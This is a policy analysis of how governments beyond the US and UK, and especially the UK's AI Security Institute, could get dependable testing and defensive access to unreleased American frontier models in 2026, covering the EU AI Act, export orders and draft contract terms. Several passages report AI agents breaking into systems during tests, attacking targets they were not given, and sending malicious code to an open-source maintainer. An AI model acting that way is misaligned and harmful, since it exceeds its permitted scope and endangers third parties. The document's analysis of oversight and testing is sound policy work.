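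The table shows the access that governments other than those of the US and UK reportedly had in 2026. A blank cell means no known public report. That is only weak evidence that a government had no access, because governments and developers often do not disclose such arrangements.

| Government | For testing | For defending national systems | Date in 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
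| EU (ENISA) | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview, reported as a Glasswing participant | Defence list June, testing confirmed 10 September | Business Standard; Business Standard |
| EU (Commission) | GPT-5.5 Cyber, offered but not known to have arrived | | Spring | The Decoder |
| Japan | | Mythos Preview, for the government and financial institutions | 2 June | Jiji Press |
| South Korea | | Mythos Preview, for Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom; no government body named | June | Business Standard |
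| Canada | | Mythos Preview, no recipient named | June | Business Standard |
| Australia | | Mythos Preview, for the government and companies | June | Information Age |
| France | | Mythos Preview, no recipient named | June | Business Standard |
| Germany | | Mythos Preview, no recipient named | June | Business Standard |
| Singapore | | | | |
| India | | Mythos Preview, no recipient named | June | Business Standard |

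The testing column is nearly empty, and even ENISA's entry is ambiguous. The Commission said that ENISA was "testing" Mythos 5, which could mean measuring the model's dangers or trying it out as a defensive tool. ENISA's job is cybersecurity, so the second is at least as likely.

Membership of the network doesn't predict who gets access. The June list included India, which is not a member, and Germany, which belongs only through the EU, but not Singapore, which helped to lead all three joint exercises. Anthropic seems to have selected partners by how much damage an attack on their software would do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It planned to prioritise safety-testing organisations around the world in a later expansion, which suggests that they were not its main concern in June.

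Defensive access also exposes the ally to the developer. If an agency asks a model on Anthropic's servers to check government software, it has to send Anthropic the code. After Anthropic's offer to ENISA, the two sides still had to settle what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*. A testing institute faces less of this risk because it can build an artificial network with no real secrets.

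### What the EU's AI Act can demand

The EU has a stronger legal position than the other governments in the table. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge the developer's compliance with the Act, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk at the European level. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

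The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. In October the Commission disclosed the first information requests, which went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the Hugging Face attack and the three break-ins by Claude models that summer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had already read what the two companies disclosed voluntarily and judged it insufficient.

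Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The difficulty is plausibly the Act's scope, which covers models that a developer has placed on the EU market but excludes research, testing and development before that point. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. But both companies sell other models in Europe, and the AI Office can ask how they secure and monitor those. Virkkunen's three subjects are company-wide practices, so the companies may have to answer even if the models in the incidents fall outside the Act.

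The same limit makes the Act a poor tool for getting early access to a model. Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the exclusion for testing probably covered the model. The AI Office could demand access once the model was on sale in Europe, but by then it was too late to change safeguards before launch. The Act probably never applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

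Mythos Preview is a harder case. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. In June the model reportedly went to European companies such as Euroclear, which settles securities trades. No court has settled whether this counts as placing the model on the EU market. The AI Office could argue that it does, and Anthropic could answer that a security programme for a few chosen partners is not commercial supply.

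If the AI Office is right, a developer that shares a restricted model with a few European companies gives European regulators a right to examine it. A cautious developer might avoid this by keeping its most dangerous models out of Europe, which would deprive European companies of defensive access.

The AI Office's powers also depend on American law. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June, an American developer would risk prosecution at home for giving the AI Office access and a fine in Europe for refusing. It would probably obey the American government and contest the fine.

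The AI Office has staff who can test a model once it gets one. It was one of three network members that ran the hacking tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But Mythos 5 went to ENISA, which has no power under the Act to demand a model. The EU got its main access of the year by negotiating, much as Britain does.

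### How many governments should test a model?

The case for giving many allies access is clearest for cyber defence. By June, early Glasswing participants had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. A Korean telephone company has to run the model on its own code to find such flaws there, because a British test report can't identify them. Each country also has software, such as its tax system, that people abroad have little reason to examine.

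Testers from more countries also bring expertise that American and British teams lack. In the July 2025 exercise, Canadian reviewers compared how two agents behaved in English and Farsi. One behaved safely in 57.1% of the English tasks but only 47.4% of the Farsi ones. When the agents began a harmful task in Farsi, they often completed only part of it. The reviewers read the transcripts and found that the agents had trouble using their tools in Farsi, which an English-speaking team might have mistaken for caution. The reviewers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

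However, language testing rarely has to happen before launch. The Canadians did their testing without any known access to an unreleased model, and a developer can correct a weakness in Farsi safeguards after release, though with some harm to users in the meantime. Expertise is therefore a stronger reason to give more institutes good access at some point than to give all of them early access.

Exclusion also causes resentment. In The Decoder's article on Europe's response to Mythos, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said he was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks. Marietje Schaake, who helped to shape the EU's code of practice for AI developers, wanted disclosure rules and oversight. Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin non-profit KIRA, thought that Europe had no plan for securing access. Governments that feel shut out may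 pass laws to get the access they were refused. American developers would then have to satisfy several sets of demands, which could easily take more of their time than setting up a few extra tester accounts.

But each new institute also adds people who could lose a password, leak a finding or run a test badly. The least secure host can matter more than the number of hosts, as in the earlier calculation for copies of a model's weights. Members of the network differ greatly in size and experience. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposes joint funding partly because some members lack the resources to take part in the network's working groups. Those members might also struggle to protect a dangerous model.

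The increase in exposure looks smaller compared with the access companies already have. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations were due to have Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had also given it to testing institutes in all eight network members other than the United States and Britain, the number of organisations would have risen by 4%. Testers may ask for a version without safeguards, which raises the risk per organisation, but companies also received Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards. An American official who accepts access for 200 companies needs a further reason to refuse eight governments. One is that a foreign government might use the model for spying, which a water company is unlikely to do.

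More testers also repeat each other's work. In the earlier timing example, a skilled team with 14 days missed a serious flaw 25% of the time. If teams work independently, two would both miss it about 6% of the time, and three about 1.6%:

0.25² ≈ 0.06

0.25³ ≈ 0.016

The second team lowers the chance of a miss by 19 percentage points and the third by less than 5. A tenth team would make almost no difference, but would need as many accounts and as much of the developer's time as the second. Teams whose methods overlap add even less. A tenth institute is worth including only if it tests for something the first nine do not.

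Repeating tests does help catch errors. In the 2024 pilot, three institutes ran the same maths test and so discovered that one score was more than six points too low. Two or three teams are enough for this, which favours giving a small group of institutes early access for testing and a much larger group of organisations access for defence. Anthropic had arranged roughly this by June.

### When one institute tests and the others read the results

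A government outside the small group could still receive its findings. Sharing them requires no additional accounts or copies of the model, and very little from the developer. This already happens to some extent. UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview within days of the announcement, so German or Japanese officials could read them as soon as British businesses could.

For issuing general warnings, another institute's findings are nearly as useful as access to the model. If a capable institute reports that a model can take over a weakly defended company network, every government can tell its hospitals to install updates faster. Officials don't need to repeat the experiment first, because the advice is sensible even if the institute has somewhat overestimated the model.

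When a decision depends on the details, recipients must also trust that the institute tested the version that attackers or customers will eventually use, and that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. In the 2024 pilot, for example, an ally that received only the British reading score of 73.3 could not have known that better instructions raised it to 82.7. A similar gap in a test of a dangerous ability could decide whether a government acts.

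They must also trust that the test worked. Singapore's faulty maths score looked plausible by itself, and the three teams found the cause only because they could read each other's code and logs. A recipient that gets only a table of results can't check the code or logs.

Even an honest summary can contain errors. Seah and colleagues' detailed analysis found that the agent Model E did worse at hacking when testers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more random, while Model F was barely affected. Their list of key findings reverses the two results, and UK AISI's online summary repeats the list, so a government that received only the summary would change the settings for the wrong model.

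A recipient also can't tell what the institute left out. The developer's contract may forbid the institute to share some results. Its government might keep quiet about a flaw that its intelligence services want to use. The institute may also hold back details because they are dangerous. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting describes a paper in which Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive material such as chemical and biological test questions and methods for getting past safeguards. This is sensible, but it means that recipients are least able to check findings about the most serious dangers.

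The institute could send full transcripts to a few trusted recipients, who could look for broken tasks, check the marking and judge whether the model had really tried. But transcripts from a model without safeguards are among the most useful things a thief could take from an institute, so each recipient would need security close to that of the original testers. It might then be simpler to give the recipient an account.

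A better option is for recipients to supply some of the tests. In the February 2025 exercise, France contributed a hacking benchmark it had developed internally, and UK AISI ran it on Mistral Large with ten attempts at each task, or about 130,000 attempts in total. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July exercise. The same method would work for a withheld model. France could send its tasks to UK AISI, which could run them through its own account and send back the scores. France would learn about the dangers it considered most important without having access to the model. However, it would have to show its tasks to UK AISI, and usually to the developer, so it would probably withhold its most secret ones.

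Findings do not help a government repair its own systems. A report may show that a model is good at finding flaws in old banking software, but it does not list the flaws in a particular Japanese bank's software. Finding those requires giving the model the bank's code.

The arrangement also makes every recipient depend on one institute's access. If Japan, Canada and Germany had relied on British tests in September 2026, they would have had no results for Mythos 5.1, because UK AISI did not have the model when it launched.

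## What terms would make allied access dependable?

UK AISI can test American models only while their developers allow it, and the US government can overrule a developer that grants access. On 16 June 2026, four days after the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a peer told the House of Lords that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. She argued that Britain's growing dependence on American companies in health, education and security was creating a "critical vulnerability", according to Westminster Brief, which reproduces the exchange. Another peer saw no hidden agenda, saying that the US government had acted on security flaws and that American companies had lost access too.

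Three weeks later, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sided with the critics. Their *Science diplomacy* (2026) is mostly about research and foreign policy, but it uses the June order to show how exposed Britain was. The MPs warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies", according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The school's own researchers had told MPs much the same the day before. The committee's main request, quoted in Out-Law's *Tech sovereignty*, was for ministers to explain how they would balance domestic capability, "bilateral dependencies with trusted partners" and wider networks of allies. Onwurah, who chairs the committee, told the Commons that the order had proved "that there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology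 Committee* (2026).

The MPs were mainly concerned with British companies and public services that use foreign technology. A testing institute is harder to protect against losing access. A hospital that loses Fable 5 can buy a similar model from another company, but UK AISI can't find out what Mythos 5 will do by testing a different model.

On 8 July Narayan described the government's answer to MPs as a "ladder of strategic leverage", in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said Britain should secure enough of what it can't make, such as Nvidia's chips, then find more suppliers, and then build its own technology in a few chosen areas. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the science committee criticised this view of sovereignty as leverage.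 Leverage might not help in a case like the June order, because the other side needs time to consider what it might lose, and 90 minutes left London no time to bargain.

By October Narayan was speaking more strongly, saying he would not accept a future in which Britain "depends on technologies it cannot understand or control", in a speech reported in Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), he says that the country must not rely "entirely" on technology built overseas. That wording still allows heavy reliance, and he did not promise a British replacement for the models that UK AISI tests.

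### Should UK AISI have legal powers?

People who want UK AISI to have legal powers may mean either a power to demand a model for testing or a power to stop its launch. In the June exchange, a peer asked for a power to "delay or prevent" launches in Britain. A power to demand access would be milder, because the developer could still release the model whatever the tests found.

Ministers have avoided committing to either. Asked about statutory powers in July 2025, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, said that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra said much the same in October 2025 (also on Parallel Parliament), and the minister in the June exchange again pointed to sector regulators.

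This answer doesn't cover unreleased models. A financial regulator can examine how a bank uses a model, but only once a British bank has the model. In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he was talking about making Britain hard to attack and did not mention powers for UK AISI.

The best argument against legal powers is that they could reduce the cooperation the institute already gets. The minister told the Lords that developers respect UK AISI and "that is why it has early access". A company might share less about its safeguards with a body that could use the information to block its product. It is also harder to write a law that makes engineers answer questions every day than one that requires access to a model.

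This argument is weaker when cooperation has already failed, as it did with Mythos 5.1. It also applies more to a power to block launches than to a power to demand access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

### Five arrangements

British ministers could try to secure access through companies, through Washington, through their own law, or by depending less on American models.

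| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who can end it | Main cost | Support or precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary company agreement | The developer, so far mostly by statements of intent | The developer | Little money, but no certainty | Current practice |
| Agreement between governments | Both governments | Either government | Concessions to Washington | The science committee asked ministers to define the role of trusted partners |
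| Standing US export authorisation for named institutes | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Security conditions and inspections | The 2025 rule on model weights favoured allies, and Lutnick exempted listed American organisations in June |
| Duty in British law, tied to selling in Britain | Developers that sell there | Parliament | Enforcement, and possibly later launches in Britain | A peer proposed a stronger version in June |
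| Domestic capability | The British government | The British government | At least £1.6 billion already committed | Ministers and the science committee |

The June order and the September request make a useful test of these arrangements, because only the order had legal force.

| Arrangement | Would it have kept access under the June order? | Would it have kept access under the September request? |
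| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary company agreement | No | Only if it was binding and the developer was willing to resist |
| Agreement between governments | Only if Washington also changed its export rules | Probably |
| Standing export authorisation | Probably, if it covered letters like June's | No |
| Duty in British law | No | Partly, for models on sale in Britain |
| Domestic capability | No | No |

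**Company agreements.** UK AISI's existing arrangements with Anthropic did not get it access to Mythos 5.1. A binding contract with a fixed delivery date would be stronger. It could not have overridden the June order, because a company can't promise to break its own country's law. But in September it would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to refuse the White House, or at least a financial penalty to cite. They might still have chosen to pay it, since the Commerce Department could do them far more damage than a British court could.

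**An agreement between governments** would best address requests like the one made in September. If the United States had promised not to ask developers to withhold models from UK AISI, the Office of the National Cyber Director's request would have broken that promise. The agreement would also have to cover informal requests, which are easy to make and hard to prove. The existing texts between the two governments contain no such promise, and the 2025 technology deal depends on progress in trade talks. A new agreement would be more dependable if a tariff dispute could not suspend it.

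A treaty would bind the US government more firmly than a memorandum would, but it would not automatically change what American law requires of a company. If Commerce sent Anthropic another letter, the company would probably obey it and leave the two governments to argue over the treaty.

Under a **standing export authorisation**, Commerce would publish a rule letting developers give named institutes query access without a licence. June's letter relied partly on a provision that rules out most of the usual exceptions, so the rule would have to state that it still applies when Commerce sends such a letter. It could also exempt listed institutes from any future letter that doesn't name them. Commerce could still cut Britain off, but only deliberately, whereas in June UK AISI probably lost access simply because the order covered all foreigners.

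An authorisation permits a developer to cooperate but does not require it to, so it would have been no use in September, when sharing the models was already legal.

Parliament could pass a law requiring developers to give UK AISI a model a fixed number of days before selling it in Britain. This would have covered Claude Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models that came out on 22 September. A developer that wanted to satisfy both governments could have launched in the United States first, then in Britain once UK AISI had finished its full test. But criminals elsewhere could have used the model against British systems in the meantime, so the law would have done more to secure the test than to give Britain early warning.

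A British law requiring access only to models sold in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not sell there. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, and Britain's smaller market gives it less leverage over a reluctant company. Under another order like June's, the developer would withdraw the model from sale and have no duty to give UK AISI access.

**Domestic capability.** In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, described a £500 million fund for British AI companies and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. She wanted the spending to give Britain "greater leverage and sovereign control". The extra £120 million that ministers promised UK AISI in October is less than a tenth of the combined £1.6 billion.

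The government does not intend this money to produce a British rival to Mythos. Narayan told MPs that it was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model, and that he preferred other kinds of AI, such as systems for discovering drugs and materials. In the Lords exchange, Lord Tarassenko said that the Alan Turing Institute, which he advises, could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Public services might be able to use that model if the US government cut off access to American ones. But it would probably be much less capable, and UK AISI could not learn what the American models can do by testing it.

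Spending on testing is more useful here because, with more staff and computers, UK AISI could test open-weight models, which nobody can take away after release. But it would learn about dangerous hacking skills some months late.

No single arrangement passes both tests. Britain would need an export authorisation to make access legal, an agreement in which the US government promises not to discourage it, and a contract that obliges the developer to provide it. Without the contract, the developer could still withhold a model for its own reasons, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos 5.1.

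### Which models, and how early?

Britain's published memoranda with developers leave open nearly everything that went wrong in 2026, including which models UK AISI should get. The institute would like every dangerous model, with and without safeguards, and every important new version. Developers want fewer tests because each one takes up their engineers' time. The American government wants to be able to withhold some models.

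De Zoete wrote to MPs that UK AISI could test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. That could serve as a threshold for access, but nobody can be sure that a model is a jump before testing it, and a developer that wanted to avoid a test could call its model a small update.

A parity clause would be easier to apply. Whenever a developer gave a model to American government testers, it would have to give UK AISI the same version. According to Kelly, Anthropic had given "similar US entities" access to Mythos 5.1, so the clause would probably have covered that model. The clause should apply to every American agency that tests for the same dangers. Otherwise a developer could avoid sharing a model with UK AISI by giving it to the National Security Agency instead of CAISI. The American government would reasonably want an exception for models built for its own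 armed forces.

For the timing, suppose again that UK AISI needs 14 days for a full test and that British departments then need eight to repair their systems. The institute must have the model 22 days before release. If the US government got it 30 days before release, as Trump's June order provides, American testers would have eight days alone with it:

30 − 14 − 8 = 8

A clause with these numbers would let the United States go first and still give Britain time to act. For a restricted model with no public launch, the 22 days could end when the first outside customer gets access. UK AISI should also hear about the model some weeks earlier, so it can write its tests in advance.

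The agreement also needs rules for suspending access. Washington won't give up the ability to act at once, for example if it thinks a spy is using a British account. Britain can accept immediate suspensions if they have a time limit. One possible clause would let either government suspend access immediately, but the suspension would expire after seven days unless that government explained in writing why it should continue. In June this might have restored access 11 days sooner, though Commerce could have written an explanation and kept the ban.

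### Testing, defence and intelligence

The permitted uses of the model will probably be the hardest term to negotiate. One of UK AISI's partners, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A developer that gives safety testers a model may not want GCHQ to use it to break into foreign networks. American officials have a similar worry, that Britain might use the model against a target the United States would rather leave alone.

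Britain has good reasons to want to use unreleased models as well as test them. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, ministers will want to use it on that software before attackers do. Terms that forbid such use would waste much of the benefit of early access.

Separate accounts would resolve most of the conflict. UK AISI would use its account only for testing. The National Cyber Security Centre could have another, under its own contract, for finding flaws in British systems. Neither agency would be allowed to use the model to attack real targets. If American officials again worried about a model reaching hostile military intelligence, Britain could point to a written ban on sharing it.

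Someone still has to check that the institute obeys the rule. The developer could read the logs, but they would reveal UK AISI's test questions, which the institute does not want the developer to see. Instead, an inspector with security clearance from both governments could read a sample of the logs in London and tell the developer only whether the use was permitted. This inspection would cost more than trusting the institute, and it would catch breaches more slowly than a developer monitoring its own servers.

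### Security and staff

An agreement on query access could borrow the rules Anthropic introduced for outside evaluators after the accidents of July 2026. Britain should accept the same rules as private American testers, but it could object to stricter ones that applied only to foreigners. If Britain held a copy of the weights, it should have to match the developer's security level on the RAND scale.

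The agreement should also set a deadline for reporting a suspected theft. The deadline would be of limited use unless the institute also monitored its tests live, because in July it took up to three days to notice a problem.

The rules on staff can be short. The institute would tell the developer how many people have access and keep a list of their names that an inspector could see. It would also need to settle in advance whether citizens of third countries may take part, because of the American rule on deemed exports. Britain could lose good researchers if it agreed to exclude all third-country citizens.

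### Who learns what the tests found?

UK AISI should tell the developer about a fault in its model or safeguards on the day the institute confirms it. The developer wants nobody else to know until it has fixed the fault, but the American government will want to know immediately if an American model is dangerous. British officials need enough detail to warn hospitals and banks, and other allies would like to see the results too.

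These interests conflict less if each recipient gets a different amount of detail. CAISI could receive the full technical findings at the same time as the developer. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive what defenders need, without the method for getting past the model's safeguards. Other allies could receive a summary and ask UK AISI to run particular tests for them. Instructions for a working attack on the safeguards would stay with the developer, CAISI and UK AISI.

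The minister told the Lords that UK AISI "publishes its findings so that others can see them as well", but the government won't say which models the institute has. A developer could have 14 days to correct a draft report and ask the institute to remove dangerous details, but it should not be able to stop publication because the results are embarrassing. The agreement could also let UK AISI publish a yearly list of the models it asked for and whether it received them. Outsiders could then tell whether developers were withholding their most worrying models. Developers would dislike the list, and it might have to appear months late to avoid revealing an unannounced product.

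Access terms need a separate rule for flaws that a model finds in other people's software. Suppose a model that UK AISI is testing finds an unknown flaw in a program that both the UK and the developer's home country use. The developer can't repair the flaw because it doesn't own the program. Either government might want to keep the flaw secret so that its intelligence services can exploit it, and each would worry that the other was doing so.

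By default, UK AISI could report a flaw to the software's maintainers within two days, and to both governments at the same time. Either government would need the other's agreement to delay this. Both countries' intelligence services would probably lose some opportunities under this rule, but October's PHP flaws show how much one weakness in widely used software can expose. If only one country runs the software, its government could decide alone.

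### Who pays when a test goes wrong?

If the open-source maintainer had accepted the malicious code in July, any companies that lost money would have had trouble deciding whether to blame UK AISI, which ran the test, or the model's developer.

An American company might also struggle to sue the British government in American courts, where foreign states are generally immune, with some exceptions. If immunity blocked a suit over an accident, the US government would have let a foreign institute test a dangerous product while American citizens bore the cost.

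A reasonable clause would require that the victim be paid before anyone settles who was at fault. Britain could agree to handle claims through a fixed procedure, without relying on immunity, and then recover money from the developer if the developer had caused the accident. Who ultimately paid would depend on who broke the agreed rules. Britain would pay if UK AISI had left open a connection it had promised to close, and the developer would pay if it had failed to mention that the model had attacked outsiders in earlier tests. If both had followed the rules, they could share the cost.

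Both the British Treasury and the developer would want a limit on the total. Without one, the developer might refuse to supply any version with the safeguards off. If the limit were too low, neither side would have much reason to test carefully.

### What can Britain offer?

The US government can already get most of what it wants from American developers without British help, so Britain has to offer something extra. Its best offer is probably testing. UK AISI could promise to send CAISI the results of every test the day the test finishes, and take on tests that the Americans lack the staff to run. This will work only if American officials believe that British testers won't cause another accident like July's, so Britain has a reason to accept strict security terms.

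Britain also provides sites and power for American data centres. At the July hearing, Liam Byrne pointed out that many beneficiaries of the government's "AI growth zones" were American companies, and cited Baroness Kidron's argument that these companies received discounted electricity. Ministers could threaten to reserve these benefits for companies that share their models. But Narayan called the zones "foundational" to Britain's own plans, so carrying out the threat would hurt Britain too.

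British diplomacy may make the bargain harder. In September Burnham asked for a single set of global principles for AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. When the White House reportedly relented in October, Butcher (2026) noted in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation, and predicted a fight. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offers UK AISI's expertise to other countries and says he wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

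An American official could reasonably wonder whether testing a shared model would give Britain material for that campaign. Britain could promise to use the findings only for testing and defence, but it would struggle to keep that promise because UK AISI is also drafting the proposed international standards. Ministers may have to choose between giving the institute that diplomatic role and making it as acceptable as possible to Washington.

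### Does the White House accord leave room for a foreign tester?

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controlling their own AI systems. Reuters reported that they agreed on deadlines at a later meeting. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

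None of these milestones mentions a foreign tester. A foreign tester would most likely get a role through the outside auditor. A company would probably not hire UK AISI as its auditor, since an auditor works under contract to the company and UK AISI answers to British ministers. But an auditor could use the institute's results or ask it to run particular tests. UK AISI's simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets it had not been given, measure the kind of behaviour that the companies have promised to control.

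An auditor's work also differs from a tester's. The auditor may find that a company has followed all of its own procedures, even though the model would attack the wrong network in a test the company never thought to run. This is a good reason to keep outside testers, but a company could still tell Britain that it already has an auditor and doesn't need another outsider.

Britain has little time if it wants the companies' new standards to include allied tests. Burnham has said that UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. One of his four aims is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. A company could meet that aim by naming UK AISI among the bodies that test its models before launch. Because the accord is voluntary, the company could later drop UK AISI from that list, so Britain would still want a contract.
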